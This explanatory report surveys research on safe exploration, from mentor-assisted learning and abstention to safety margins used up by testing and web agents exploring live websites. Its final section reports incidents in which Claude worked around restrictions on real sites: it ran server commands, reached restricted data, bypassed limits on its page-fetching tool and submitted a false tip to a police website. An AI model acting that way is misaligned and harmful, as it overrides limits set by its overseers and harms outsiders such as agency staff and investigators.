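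The regret and the number of questions grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor in the regret. This is slower than $T$, so the average loss and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both shrink to zero. They shrink slowly unless $n$ is small, because the exponent is otherwise very close to 1. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first such guarantee for problems with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes.

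| State variables | Steps with a question, in a run of a million | Length of run at which 1% of steps have a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^8$ steps |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ steps |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{24}$ steps |
| 12 | 59% | $10^{52}$ steps |

(These figures leave out constants.)

At 60 steps a second, $10^8$ steps take 19 days and $10^{12}$ take more than 500 years. The number of questions grows exponentially with the number of variables, because the agent needs an earlier question near every state it might reach. If "near" means within about a tenth of each variable's range, one variable takes roughly 10 questions, two take 100, and the 12 that describe a helicopter's position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation take a trillion. These are worst-case bounds, and Plaut and colleagues expect that records collected beforehand could greatly reduce them. Real systems also tend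 to stay in a small part of the space.

A more basic difficulty is that the agent must measure the distance between states perfectly. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well trained agents recognise an unfamiliar situation in practice, using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere during testing, and without help the agent often ran past it to the right-hand wall. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor.

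Asking for help whenever it was unsure which action to take improved the agent's performance. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin appeared in the wrong place. Using an anomaly detector to look for unusual scenes worked somewhat better. Asking at random moments worked clearly better than asking when unsure, and about as well as the best version of the detector.

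Trinh and colleagues showed that better timing was possible by training a system on the test levels to decide when to ask, using the raw images. It asked on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never otherwise, and it far outperformed asking at random. They suggest that the original agent's internal representation left out the coin because the agent could succeed during training just by running right. An agent can't notice that an object is out of place if it doesn't represent the object. In CoinRun, an agent that asks too late misses one coin, but asking can't help an agent that has already entered a trap.

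A designer couldn't normally train on the test conditions like this. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) introduces a set of test environments that impose that restriction. The agent never interacts with the expert during training, but must still learn when to ask for help in environments that have changed.

### If the mentor is wrong or slow

None of these proofs requires the mentor to be very good at the task, but a mentor that makes fatal mistakes can lead the agent to make them too. Mentee follows its mentor into a trap whenever the mentor enters one while in control. Kosoy's agent treats an action as safe if the advisor would ever take it, however rarely. If a pilot makes a particular fatal error once in 10,000 flights, an agent advised by that pilot may count the error as safe and, if it looks profitable, choose it every time. Kosoy's theorem doesn't rule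 this out, because such an advisor no longer meets its conditions. Plaut and colleagues measure regret relative to the mentor, so if the mentor goes to Hell, an agent that also goes there has no regret.

A designer could instead let the agent choose its own actions and have the mentor veto dangerous ones. Cohen and colleagues agree that this is better if the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, because the mentor interferes less with an agent that is doing well. But they think that in complicated environments a mentor may stay safe just by avoiding strange actions, without being able to tell which of them are dangerous. Such a mentor can safely act for the agent, but might fail to veto a dangerous action that the agent proposes.

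All three methods also assume that the mentor responds within the same step. A person takes perhaps a quarter of a second to react, and in that time the model car that Wendl and colleagues tested would receive 15 commands. The agent therefore needs a safe fallback policy to follow while it waits, as well as a mentor. It could ask for help earlier, but then it would have to predict which states it will find unfamiliar, and the agent in CoinRun couldn't recognise such states even when it reached them.

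### Abstaining when there is no one to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the agent receives an input, such as a description of a patient, and either abstains or commits to a policy it learned earlier. Abstaining always gives a reward of zero, while committing gives at most 1 and has no limit on its losses. The agent knows that committing is worthwhile for one typical input, and that the reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. An input's distance from the typical one therefore limits how bad a mistake can be.

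The paper first shows that some caution is necessary. If extreme inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But caution can't always succeed. If every input in a run of $T$ rounds lies at distance $T$ from the typical one, the agent can't test whether committing is good without risking a loss of about $LT$, and it can't get a good guarantee by abstaining either.

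Between these extremes, their algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws a trusted region around the typical input, with radius $\ln T$, and abstains on everything outside.
2. It divides the region into small cubes and commits on any input in a cube it knows little about.
3. It keeps an average of the rewards from each cube. When even an optimistic estimate for a cube is negative, it abstains there permanently.

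In a run of a million rounds the radius is 13.8, so with $L = 1$ a single mistake loses at most about 14 points. The agent still discovers harm by causing it, but only where it can tolerate the harm. Liaw and Plaut prove that the average regret shrinks to zero for inputs drawn independently from any fixed distribution. The dimension again weakens the bound, as do the logarithms. Even with a single input variable and constants left out, the bound is no better than the loss from always abstaining unless the run lasts at least about 25 million rounds.

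The method also requires that doing nothing be safe. This may be true of a program that recommends treatments, if a doctor takes the cases it declines, but a helicopter in flight can't abstain. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model has no real traps, because any given loss becomes tolerable in a long enough run. If an agent facing Heaven or Hell could abstain, abstaining forever would keep it out of Hell, but it would never learn which action led to Heaven.

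## A device whose safety margin is used up by testing it

With most machines, an agent can send a gentle command and stop if the result looks bad. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, describes a device for which this doesn't work, because every informative test permanently uses up some of its safety margin.

### A healthy device or a worn one

In each of $T$ rounds, the agent chooses a command $u_t$ between 0 and $U$ and earns a reward of $u_t$. The device has a thermal margin $d_t$, which must never fall below zero. It changes as

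$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \theta u_t^2$$

where $\theta$ is the wear parameter. A healthy device has $\theta = 0$ and can run at full power forever. A worn one has a positive $\theta$ and loses margin with every command. The agent doesn't know which kind it has and can't read the margin. After each command, it gets only a noisy reading,

$$y_t = \theta u_t + \xi_t$$

where $\xi_t$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$.

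Suppose a worn device has $\theta = 1$, the margin starts at 2, the noise variance is 1, the maximum command is 1 and the run lasts 10,000 rounds. An agent that knows the device is healthy sends the maximum command every round and earns 10,000. An agent that assumes wear must keep the sum of its squared commands to at most 2. Its best plan is to send a command of about 0.014 every round, which earns about 141 in total.

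Saligrama usually requires a learning agent to have at most a $1/T^2$ probability of exceeding the margin at any point in the run, which is one in 100 million here. The agent must meet this limit on whichever device it has, including a worn one, even if worn devices are rare.

### Why the deciding evidence comes too late

*Commitment* is the first action after which no safe continuation remains if the device is worn. The agent can always switch to sending zero, so it has a safe continuation as long as its squared commands add up to no more than 2. It can send two commands at full power, but a third would commit it. The agent has to commit to earn much more than 141.

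The committing command also produces a reading, which may be informative. But the agent sees that reading only after it has chosen the command and a worn device has already overrun its margin. Saligrama therefore counts only the *information before commitment*, the evidence from readings that arrive before the agent chooses the committing action.

The evidence is the expected logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the readings are on a healthy device and on a worn one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, and one nat corresponds to a ratio of $e$, or about 2.7.

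A command $u$ yields $\theta^2 u^2 / (2\sigma^2)$ nats and costs a worn device $\theta u^2$ of margin. Each unit of margin therefore buys $\theta / (2\sigma^2)$ nats, which is half a nat in this example. If the margin starts at $d_0$, the most the agent can learn before it commits is

$$I_{\text{pre}} = \frac{\theta d_0}{2\sigma^2} = 1 \text{ nat}$$

It makes no difference whether the agent sends two large commands or thousands of tiny ones, and a longer run doesn't help. The random changes to Google's fans and valves kept adding information as long as they continued, but persistent excitation would eventually overrun this device if it were worn.

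To commit reliably on a healthy device while almost never committing on a worn one, the agent needs about $\log(1/\eta)$ nats of evidence, where $\eta$ is the permitted risk. A risk of one in 100 million requires about 18.4 nats. The agent could collect these with 37 commands at full power, but a worn device would exceed its safety margin on the third command.

Suppose the agent sends the two safe full-power commands and averages the readings. The average has a standard deviation of about 0.71 and is centred on 0 if the device is healthy and on 1 if it is worn. To stay within the permitted risk, the agent may commit only when the average is below about −2.97. A healthy device produces such a low average about once in 74,000 runs, so the agent will almost certainly never go on to use full power, even though it is safe on a healthy device.

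### The lower bound on regret

Few systems allow such a direct calculation. Saligrama proves a general lower bound on regret, measured against a safe controller that knows the device's true condition. For this device, the simple version is

$$R_T \ge G_T\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-I_{\text{pre}}} - \eta\right) - UT\eta$$

where $G_T$ is the reward that the agent can earn only by committing, in this case $10{,}000 - 141 = 9{,}859$. The argument goes like this:

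1. If the device is worn, committing breaks the safety limit, so the agent may commit with a probability of at most $\eta$.
2. The agent has at most one nat of evidence when it decides, so its chance of committing can't be very different if the device is healthy.
3. A healthy device therefore leaves the agent uncommitted with a probability of at least $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-1} - \eta$, or about 18%.
4. Each uncommitted run loses at least 9,859 points, so the average loss is at least about 1,813.

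The last term in the formula accounts for reward earned in runs that break the safety limit and is negligible here. A more exact version of step 3 raises the 18% to about 93% and the regret bound to about 9,191.

In a run of a million rounds, the agent would need 27.6 nats but could still safely collect only one. The simple bound would rise to about 184,000, the same loss per round as before. Because regret grows in proportion to $T$, the agent never catches up.

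Saligrama proves the same kind of result for a linear system with a quadratic cost, similar to those in which Simchowitz and Foster showed that random noise is enough exploration. One of the system's two inputs uses up a hidden margin, and the agent can't tell which, even though it sees the state perfectly. Regret again grows in proportion to $T$. Simple dynamics therefore don't guarantee that an agent can learn safely from small inputs.

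### A car whose safest action is also informative

Saligrama contrasts this with a car that drives towards a wall and has to stop in time. In each episode, the car starts at distance $D$ from the wall, and the agent chooses the initial speed, which is also the reward. It then brakes as hard as it can. If the braking efficiency is $\theta$, the stopping distance from speed $v$ is $v^2/(2\theta)$, so the fastest safe speed is

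$$v^\star = \sqrt{2D\theta}$$

The agent knows only that $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 1.5. With $D = 1$, it can begin at a speed of 1, which is safe even with the worst brakes. When it brakes, it gets a noisy measurement of $\theta$. Someone then returns the car to the start, and the agent can repeat the experiment with nothing used up.

With noise of standard deviation 0.3, a single stop in the car yields about 1.4 nats for distinguishing an efficiency of 1 from one of 0.5, more than all the safe tests of the worn device combined. Fourteen stops yield more than 18.4 nats. The agent learns about the car's brakes because it brakes fully to stay safe, whereas the safest command on the worn device is zero, from which it learns nothing.

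The agent still has to use the data cautiously. If it set its speed from the average of its measurements, it would overestimate the brakes half the time. More data would make the overshoots smaller but no less frequent. The chance of at least one overshoot in the first 11 episodes is 82%. Saligrama's agent uses the lower end of a confidence interval that holds for all episodes at once. As the interval narrows, the agent drives faster, much as ActSafe widens its set of permitted policies.

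Its regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T \log T}$. Ignoring constants, this bound averages 0.03 per episode over 10,000 episodes and 0.004 over a million. In 20,000 simulated runs of 5,000 episodes each, the car never hit the wall. The proof assumes that $\theta$ stays fixed. If hard braking wore out the brakes, the car would have a problem much like the worn device's.

### Poor performance, risk or another source of information

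A better learning algorithm can't help when safe tests reveal too little, because the evidence isn't in the data. The designer can accept the 141 points, which may well be the right decision if safety matters much more than output.

A second option is to accept more risk. If the designer tolerates a 1% chance of overrunning a worn device, the two-command test lets the agent commit on a healthy one 18% of the time, and the average reward is about 1,800. At a 10% risk, the agent commits 55% of the time and the average reward is about 5,500. Both risks are high for a machine that breaks when it runs out of margin.

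Risk is easier to accept when slightly exceeding a limit does only slightly more harm. In *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) give the example of a drug trial in which doctors choose a mixture of drugs without knowing its benefits or side effects. Their algorithm considers every mixture that could plausibly be safe, whereas cautious methods allow only those that are almost certainly safe. If the doctors disregard violations below some small size, both the regret and the remaining violations grow only as $\log^2 T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. When a trial grows from 10,000 rounds to 100 million, $\log^2 T$ grows fourfold and $\sqrt{T}$ a hundredfold. Saligrama notes that the newer theorem does not cover a limit on total violations, because such a limit can permit the exploration that a strict limit on the probability of any violation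 forbids.

The designer can also look for information that doesn't use up margin. Suppose a sensor measures the margin itself, with the same noise. The agent sends one full-power command and then waits. A worn device now has a margin of 1, while a healthy one still has 2, and each later reading adds half a nat of evidence. After about 37 rounds of waiting, the agent has the evidence it needs, and a healthy device can run at full power for nearly all the remaining time. The original sensor responds only to the current command, so its readings would provide no evidence during the wait.

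*Repair-before-veto control for safe lithium-ion fast charging* (2026) applies a similar idea to a battery whose cooling may be faulty. The controller has no accurate model of the fault. It adjusts the charging current based on whichever of its measured margins is smallest: voltage, temperature or lithium plating (a metal deposit that damages the cell).

A simulator is less useful when the agent must find out whether a device is healthy or worn. Chan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Empowered Intelligent Agent*, trained their battery-charging agent entirely in simulation, partly because aggressive trial and error could harm real cells. They also note that a charging plan optimised for a fresh cell may not suit an aged one. A simulator can show how both kinds of cell respond, but it can't identify which kind is on the charger. Saligrama's agent already has exact models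 of healthy and worn devices, so simulating them would give it no new information.

Testing on a spare device has a similar limit, because the results carry over only if the spare is in the same condition. NASA used a spare in 2009, after its rover Spirit got stuck in soft soil on Mars. According to Astronomy's *Rover Spirit embedded in martian soil* (2009), the wheels had slipped and partly buried themselves during attempts to free the rover, which made its position worse. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Preparing for Next Test* (2009) describes how engineers then tested manoeuvres with another rover in a sandbox before sending Spirit more driving commands. The tests put Spirit at no risk, but the sandbox could only imitate the soil on Mars. The team parked Spirit for the winter the following February (NASA, *Spirit Finishes Pre-Winter Drives*, 2010), and it never got free.

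Testing can help even when it doesn't identify the faulty component. In another of Saligrama's simulations, one of eight components is drifting towards its limit, and the agent can inspect one component per round for 36 rounds. It must then protect every component it still suspects, which slows the whole system. On average, the agent narrowed the list to 3.6 suspects and earned 0.39 points a round, compared with 0.16 for protecting all eight and 1 for knowing the faulty one from the start. It never wrongly ruled out the faulty component in 100,000 runs.

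### Which real systems fit

The theorem doesn't require linear dynamics or any particular kind of noise, but it does require the safety guarantee to hold for every condition the device might plausibly be in. Moldovan and Abbeel's rule for their rover instead averaged the risk over the possibilities, weighted by their probability. Under that rule, a designer who was already 99% sure that the device was healthy could run it at full power immediately, with a 1% risk.

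Regret grows in proportion to $T$ only if committing also brings a gain that grows at that rate, which is why the healthy device in the example never loses margin. If it wore out slowly, even an agent that knew its condition would eventually have to hold back. Over long runs, both that agent's reward and the learning agent's regret would grow only as $\sqrt{T}$, although a fixed share of the gap between the two agents would remain. The theorem proves that an agent with too little information before commitment must lose reward, but it doesn't prove that one with plenty of information can safely reach the better way of operating.

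The agent's information stays limited only if the margin is hidden and doesn't recover. A thermal margin often does recover, because hot machines cool down. If the example device regained just 0.01 of margin per round, the agent could collect 18.4 nats in about 3,500 rounds. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot whose motors heat up with the square of their torque, much like the worn device. But the robot measures the temperature of all twelve motors, and they cool when it rests. The team could therefore run it for hours at a time to fit a thermal model, always keeping the motors below the robot's shutdown temperature.

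Hidden, permanent damage such as metal fatigue fits much better. Saligrama sketches a version for flutter testing, in which stronger shaking gives a clearer signal but uses up more of the structure's fatigue life. *A decision theoretic approach towards planning of proof load tests* (Kapoor, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) likewise explains that a heavier load reveals more about a bridge's strength but may damage it irreversibly. Engineers therefore measure strain, cracks and bending during the test and stop at set limits. These measurements work like the better sensor if they give a warning before the damage occurs.

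Pipelines are only a partial example of a device whose safety margin is used up by testing. To check old welds, operators fill a pipe with water and raise the pressure above its normal operating level, which can enlarge the cracks they are looking for. In full-scale tests, Leis and Brust, in *Hydrotesting Effects*, found that repeated pressurisation could cause significant crack growth and make pipes fail well below the pressure that existing methods predicted. However, Kolovich and Kiefner (2013), in *Effectiveness of Hydrostatic Testing*, reviewed repeated tests on 2,096 miles of pipeline and consider it extremely unlikely that a test would weaken a pipe enough for it to fail at its operating pressure. On one line, 27 seams failed in a single round of testing, and the operator could repair them before the pipe went back into service. Operators plan for such failures during tests, but a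 worn device that exceeds its safety margin cannot be run again.

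## Web agents that explore live websites

A *web agent* is a program that uses a large language model to operate a browser. At each step, it reads a text description of the page, including its links, buttons and form fields, and chooses an action such as clicking or typing. On a live website, a click can charge a credit card or send a message to a stranger.

A web agent's language model has learned from its training what a shopping cart is, but not whether a particular shop's "Continue" button opens another page or places the order. The page doesn't show everything either, because the shop keeps its orders and accounts on a server. An agent that explores the site learns a dynamics model of it. *Go-Browse* (Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) compares earlier results that suggest exploration helps. Agents trained by exploring the relevant sites completed 16% of their test tasks, compared with 6% for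 agents trained on general how-to articles.

### Two ways to explore a site

Go-Browse keeps a list of pages that it has found but not fully explored, starting with the home page. It then repeats these steps:

1. It takes a page from the list. One agent clicks around for up to 15 steps to find neighbouring pages, and proposes tasks that involve reaching them.
2. Other agents look for things a user might do on the page itself.
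3. A strong model attempts each task up to three times, and another model judges whether it succeeded. Go-Browse drops any task that fails every time.
4. Cheaper models attempt the remaining tasks, sometimes from this page and sometimes from the home page.
5. Any new page that the agents reach along the way joins the list.

Because each round starts from a page already on the list, the agents don't waste steps finding it again. On 100 pages, Gandhi and Neubig collected 9,504 successful attempts and 17,245 failed ones for about $976. Training a small language model on the successes raised its score on a standard set of 812 tasks from 8.3% to 21.7%. Whatever the model learned about the sites is mixed in with its policy, not held in a separate dynamics model.

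In *WebATLAS*, Cheng, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built an explicit model of a website. Before the agent receives any task, several explorers browse the site with different instructions and degrees of randomness. Their prompts encourage them to visit new parts of the site, and they get no reward for completing tasks. A language model then turns their records into a map whose entries each give a page, an action and a summary of what changed. It also lists the site's rules and hazards, such as a date field that accepts only one format.

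When the agent later works on a task, it proposes several actions and looks up their results in the map. It repeats this from each predicted page, so that it compares whole sequences of actions before it takes the first step. A sequence $\hat{\tau}$ with estimated value $V(\hat{\tau})$ gets the score

$$\tilde{V}(\hat{\tau}) = V(\hat{\tau}) \prod_{(s,a) \in \hat{\tau}} \big(1 - U(s,a)\big)$$

where $U(s,a)$ is the uncertainty about the result of action $a$ on page $s$. If a two-step sequence is worth 0.8 and its steps have uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.5, the score is $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.36$. A familiar sequence worth only 0.5 would beat it.

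The agent completed 63% of 165 tasks, compared with 47.9% for the agent it was based on. A map that held only the raw pages, without the summaries, lowered the original agent's score to 44.8%.

Both teams explored WebArena, a set of working copies of common kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a site for sharing code. Researchers run the copies on their own computers, so an explorer can order everything in the shop and nothing is shipped. Gandhi and Neubig tested their trained model on 136 live websites, but only after the exploration was over. They note that the same procedure could collect data on other sites. If it ran on a live shop, each of the roughly 196,000 steps in their dataset would be an action on the real site.

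### What an agent can't undo online

Returning to a website's home page doesn't reverse what an agent did on the site. A shop may refund a purchase after someone has already packed it, a message can't be taken back once the recipient has read it, a deleted record may have no backup, and a submitted form may start an official process. A website still looks very safe to explore by the standard that Moldovan and Abbeel set for their Mars rover, because the agent can nearly always get back to the home page by entering its address.

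These harms mostly fall on people outside the experiment, such as the seller, the recipient or the clerk who reads the form. Google's engineers tried random fan speeds in their own data centre, but a shopkeeper whose site an agent explores usually hasn't agreed to the experiment and may not know that the visitor is a program.

### A search that treats some actions as final

Many web agents use *tree search*, trying one sequence of actions and going back to try another if the first leads nowhere. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier tree-search agents for assuming that they can reverse every action. Some of these agents go back by resetting the site and replaying their steps, but a visitor to a live site can't reset it.

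WebOperator distinguishes *safe* actions, which change only temporary things such as the scroll position, from *destructive* ones, which change stored data. It handles them as follows:

1. A language model proposes up to three actions, and a scoring model estimates how useful each one is without carrying it out.
2. A simple check flags possible destructive actions. It flags most button clicks and uses of the Enter key, but exempts links and buttons with labels such as "search" or "back".
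3. The agent generally tries safe actions first and postpones the flagged ones.
4. After each action, it looks at the type of request the browser sent. Some types normally only fetch a page, while others normally change data on the server.
5. If the action changed data, the agent discards every earlier page from its search and starts again from the current one.

To go back after safe actions, the agent first tries the return in a separate browser tab. It abandons the attempt if the pages no longer match its records.

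WebOperator, using the language model GPT-4o, completed 54.6% of the 812 WebArena tasks, compared with 37.2% for the best earlier tree search using the same model. It backtracked at least once in about 40% of its successful runs. On 129 tasks on live websites, WebOperator scored 63.6%, compared with 48.8% for another agent, though most of these sites, such as arXiv and Wolfram Alpha, are for looking up information.

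The contribution of handling destructive actions is less clear. In a smaller test of 155 tasks, plain tree search lowered the success rate from 54.8% to 51.6%. Adding the handling of destructive actions and saved return points left it at 51.6%. A new rule for choosing actions, which includes postponing destructive ones, raised the rate to 58.7%, and adding rehearsed returns raised it to 60%.

These figures measure completed tasks, and Dihan and colleagues don't count unwanted orders or messages. Their method mainly protects the search from becoming confused after a permanent change. The first check is cautious, since only about 37% of the actions it flagged turned out to be destructive, but it treats nothing as destructive while the user is logged out, even though many public forms don't require an account. A link that deletes a record through an ordinary page request would pass both checks,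 and the agent might repeat the request when going back. Dihan and colleagues describe the rehearsed return as a backup when the checks fail, but it can't take back a message the agent has already sent.

### Predicting the result of a click

An agent could avoid many of these mistakes if it could predict what a button does before clicking it. WebDreamer was an early system that made such predictions. According to *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026), its developers explored real websites at random and had a model describe how the screenshot changed after each action. The later WebSynthesis learned from random exploration of WebArena and used its predictions in a tree search.

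Xiao and colleagues trained WebWorld on a much larger scale, with over a million records. The model generates the next page from the pages and actions so far. Their largest source of website data was crawlers that took random actions on live sites, including clicking buttons and filling in forms. The crawlers made 293,511 runs of 3 to 10 steps each, which is at least 880,000 random actions. Language-model agents explored in another 38,356 runs. Some of these agents had instructions to choose whatever would reveal the most, much like the robots that explore by information gain. Their instructions also banned submitting forms, posting, paying, deleting anything or logging in. Xiao and colleagues describe no such ban for the random crawlers, although these crawlers obeyed sites' standard instructions to automated visitors.

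A language model judged whether each prediction showed the main effect of the action. WebWorld's largest version scored 71.0% on average, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, a much more general model. After training on 8,000 runs simulated by WebWorld, a small agent completed 20.7% of WebArena tasks, up from 9.8%. Using WebWorld to check actions in advance helped less. On a set of simple web tasks, an agent that used it to compare three possible actions at each step improved from 64.3% to 65.5%, or to 67.5% when a better model judged the predicted pages.

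Xiao and colleagues also found that WebWorld too often predicts that the agent's action will succeed. This is a serious flaw in a safety check, because an agent that is about to make a mistake needs an accurate prediction of failure.

### Plausible predictions that leave out the danger

In *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026) tested whether such predictions contain what an agent needs to make a safe decision. In one of their examples, an agent is about to install a software update from an unverified source. A model predicts that the update will install successfully, which may well be true but leaves out the reason not to install it.

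Their test set has 3,000 cases, 600 safe and 2,400 unsafe. The unsafe cases cover five kinds of risk: hidden instructions on a page, unauthorised payments or permissions, malicious downloads, stolen passwords and leaked data. Each case gives the model a goal, a set of rules, a page and a proposed action. The model must predict the action's result, list the evidence that bears on safety, and choose whether to carry out the action, ask the user or block it. It should ask when the user could settle the matter by clarifying what they want or have authorised.

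People rated 300 predictions from each of ten models and found 86.1% plausible. The published percentages imply that they found about 86.5% of the predictions for unsafe actions plausible and 84.5% of those for safe ones, so a plausible prediction did not indicate that an action was safe. In the unsafe cases from this sample, the models listed only 23–38% of the relevant evidence.

The table shows results for some of the models on the full test set.

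| Model | Unsafe actions carried out | Correctly asked | Correctly blocked | Evidence listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (general model) | 0.8% | 74.3% | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| WebSynthesis | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 28.2% |
| WebWorld, smallest version | 7.0% | 0.5% | 91.5% | 36.9% |
| WebWorld, largest version | 5.2% | 40.6% | 82.5% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after safety training | 0.0% | 26.2% | 97.7% | 93.3% |

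(Each "correctly" column covers only the cases where that was the right decision.)

WebSynthesis rarely allowed an unsafe action, but it never asked the user when it should have. WebWorld listed more of the evidence than WebSynthesis did, but it also carried out more of the unsafe actions.

The last row shows a model that Hu and colleagues trained to list the evidence. It listed far more than before, but still asked in only about a quarter of the cases where it should have. After the same training, Llama listed 88% of the evidence, but its rate of correctly asking fell from 74.3% to 0.5%. Most of that drop came before the final training updates.

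Hu and colleagues recovered much of the lost ability by combining the scores that the two trained models gave to each decision and fitting a new rule for choosing between the decisions. This system was right 96.2% of the time, averaged over the three decisions, and carried out no unsafe actions. But on 30 sets of three matched cases, in which the right answer depended on what the user had authorised, it got all three right in only 8.9% of the sets, compared with 73.3% for the original Llama. The high average is therefore weak evidence that the system can tell what a user has permitted.

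No model in the study acted on a live site. The raters judged whether predictions were plausible, without checking whether they came true. The results show that these models leave out important evidence, but they don't measure how often an agent that relied on them would cause harm.

### Where the data on harmful actions would come from

To keep an agent from doing harm, a dynamics model must predict the results of harmful actions, and the direct way to collect data on those results is to take the actions. Xiao and colleagues told agents not to submit forms, so those agents could not record what happens after a submission. The random crawlers may have recorded some submissions, but only by submitting forms on other people's websites.

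Even those records would contain only the next page. A false report and a true one may both lead to a thank-you page, while the false report causes harm later in someone's office. A model trained on web pages could predict the thank-you page perfectly without predicting that harm.

The problem is less severe than for a robot that has never fallen, because a language model trained on text about purchases and complaints can predict that an order will cost money without placing one. Researchers can also write unsafe examples by hand, as Hu and colleagues did for part of their data, or let agents submit anything on copies of websites. But a copy of a shop has no warehouse staff or customers, so it leaves out the effects on them.

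### Unintended actions on real websites

Tests of web agents have already affected outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what its language model, Claude, did on real websites during tests and everyday internal work. The cases fall into four groups: running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching restricted data, and getting around limits on its own tool for fetching pages. Some involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact and it has notified each agency involved.

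According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July, it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them 81 days later. They found that the tip had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators. The police said in a statement that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

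None of these actions appears to have been exploration to learn how a website behaves. Anthropic describes most of them as persistence, meaning that Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The police tip is the closest to exploration, because Go-Browse's agents also invent tasks for a page and then perform them. But Fortune doesn't report why Claude had this assignment, and nothing in its account suggests that Claude was building a dynamics model. The incident shows that a test on a live website can reach people who have no part in it, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous exploration policies are.

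According to Fortune, Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders during those tests but makes the results less informative about real websites. Gandhi and Neubig's model did worse on live sites than on the copies it had explored, although the tasks also differed.
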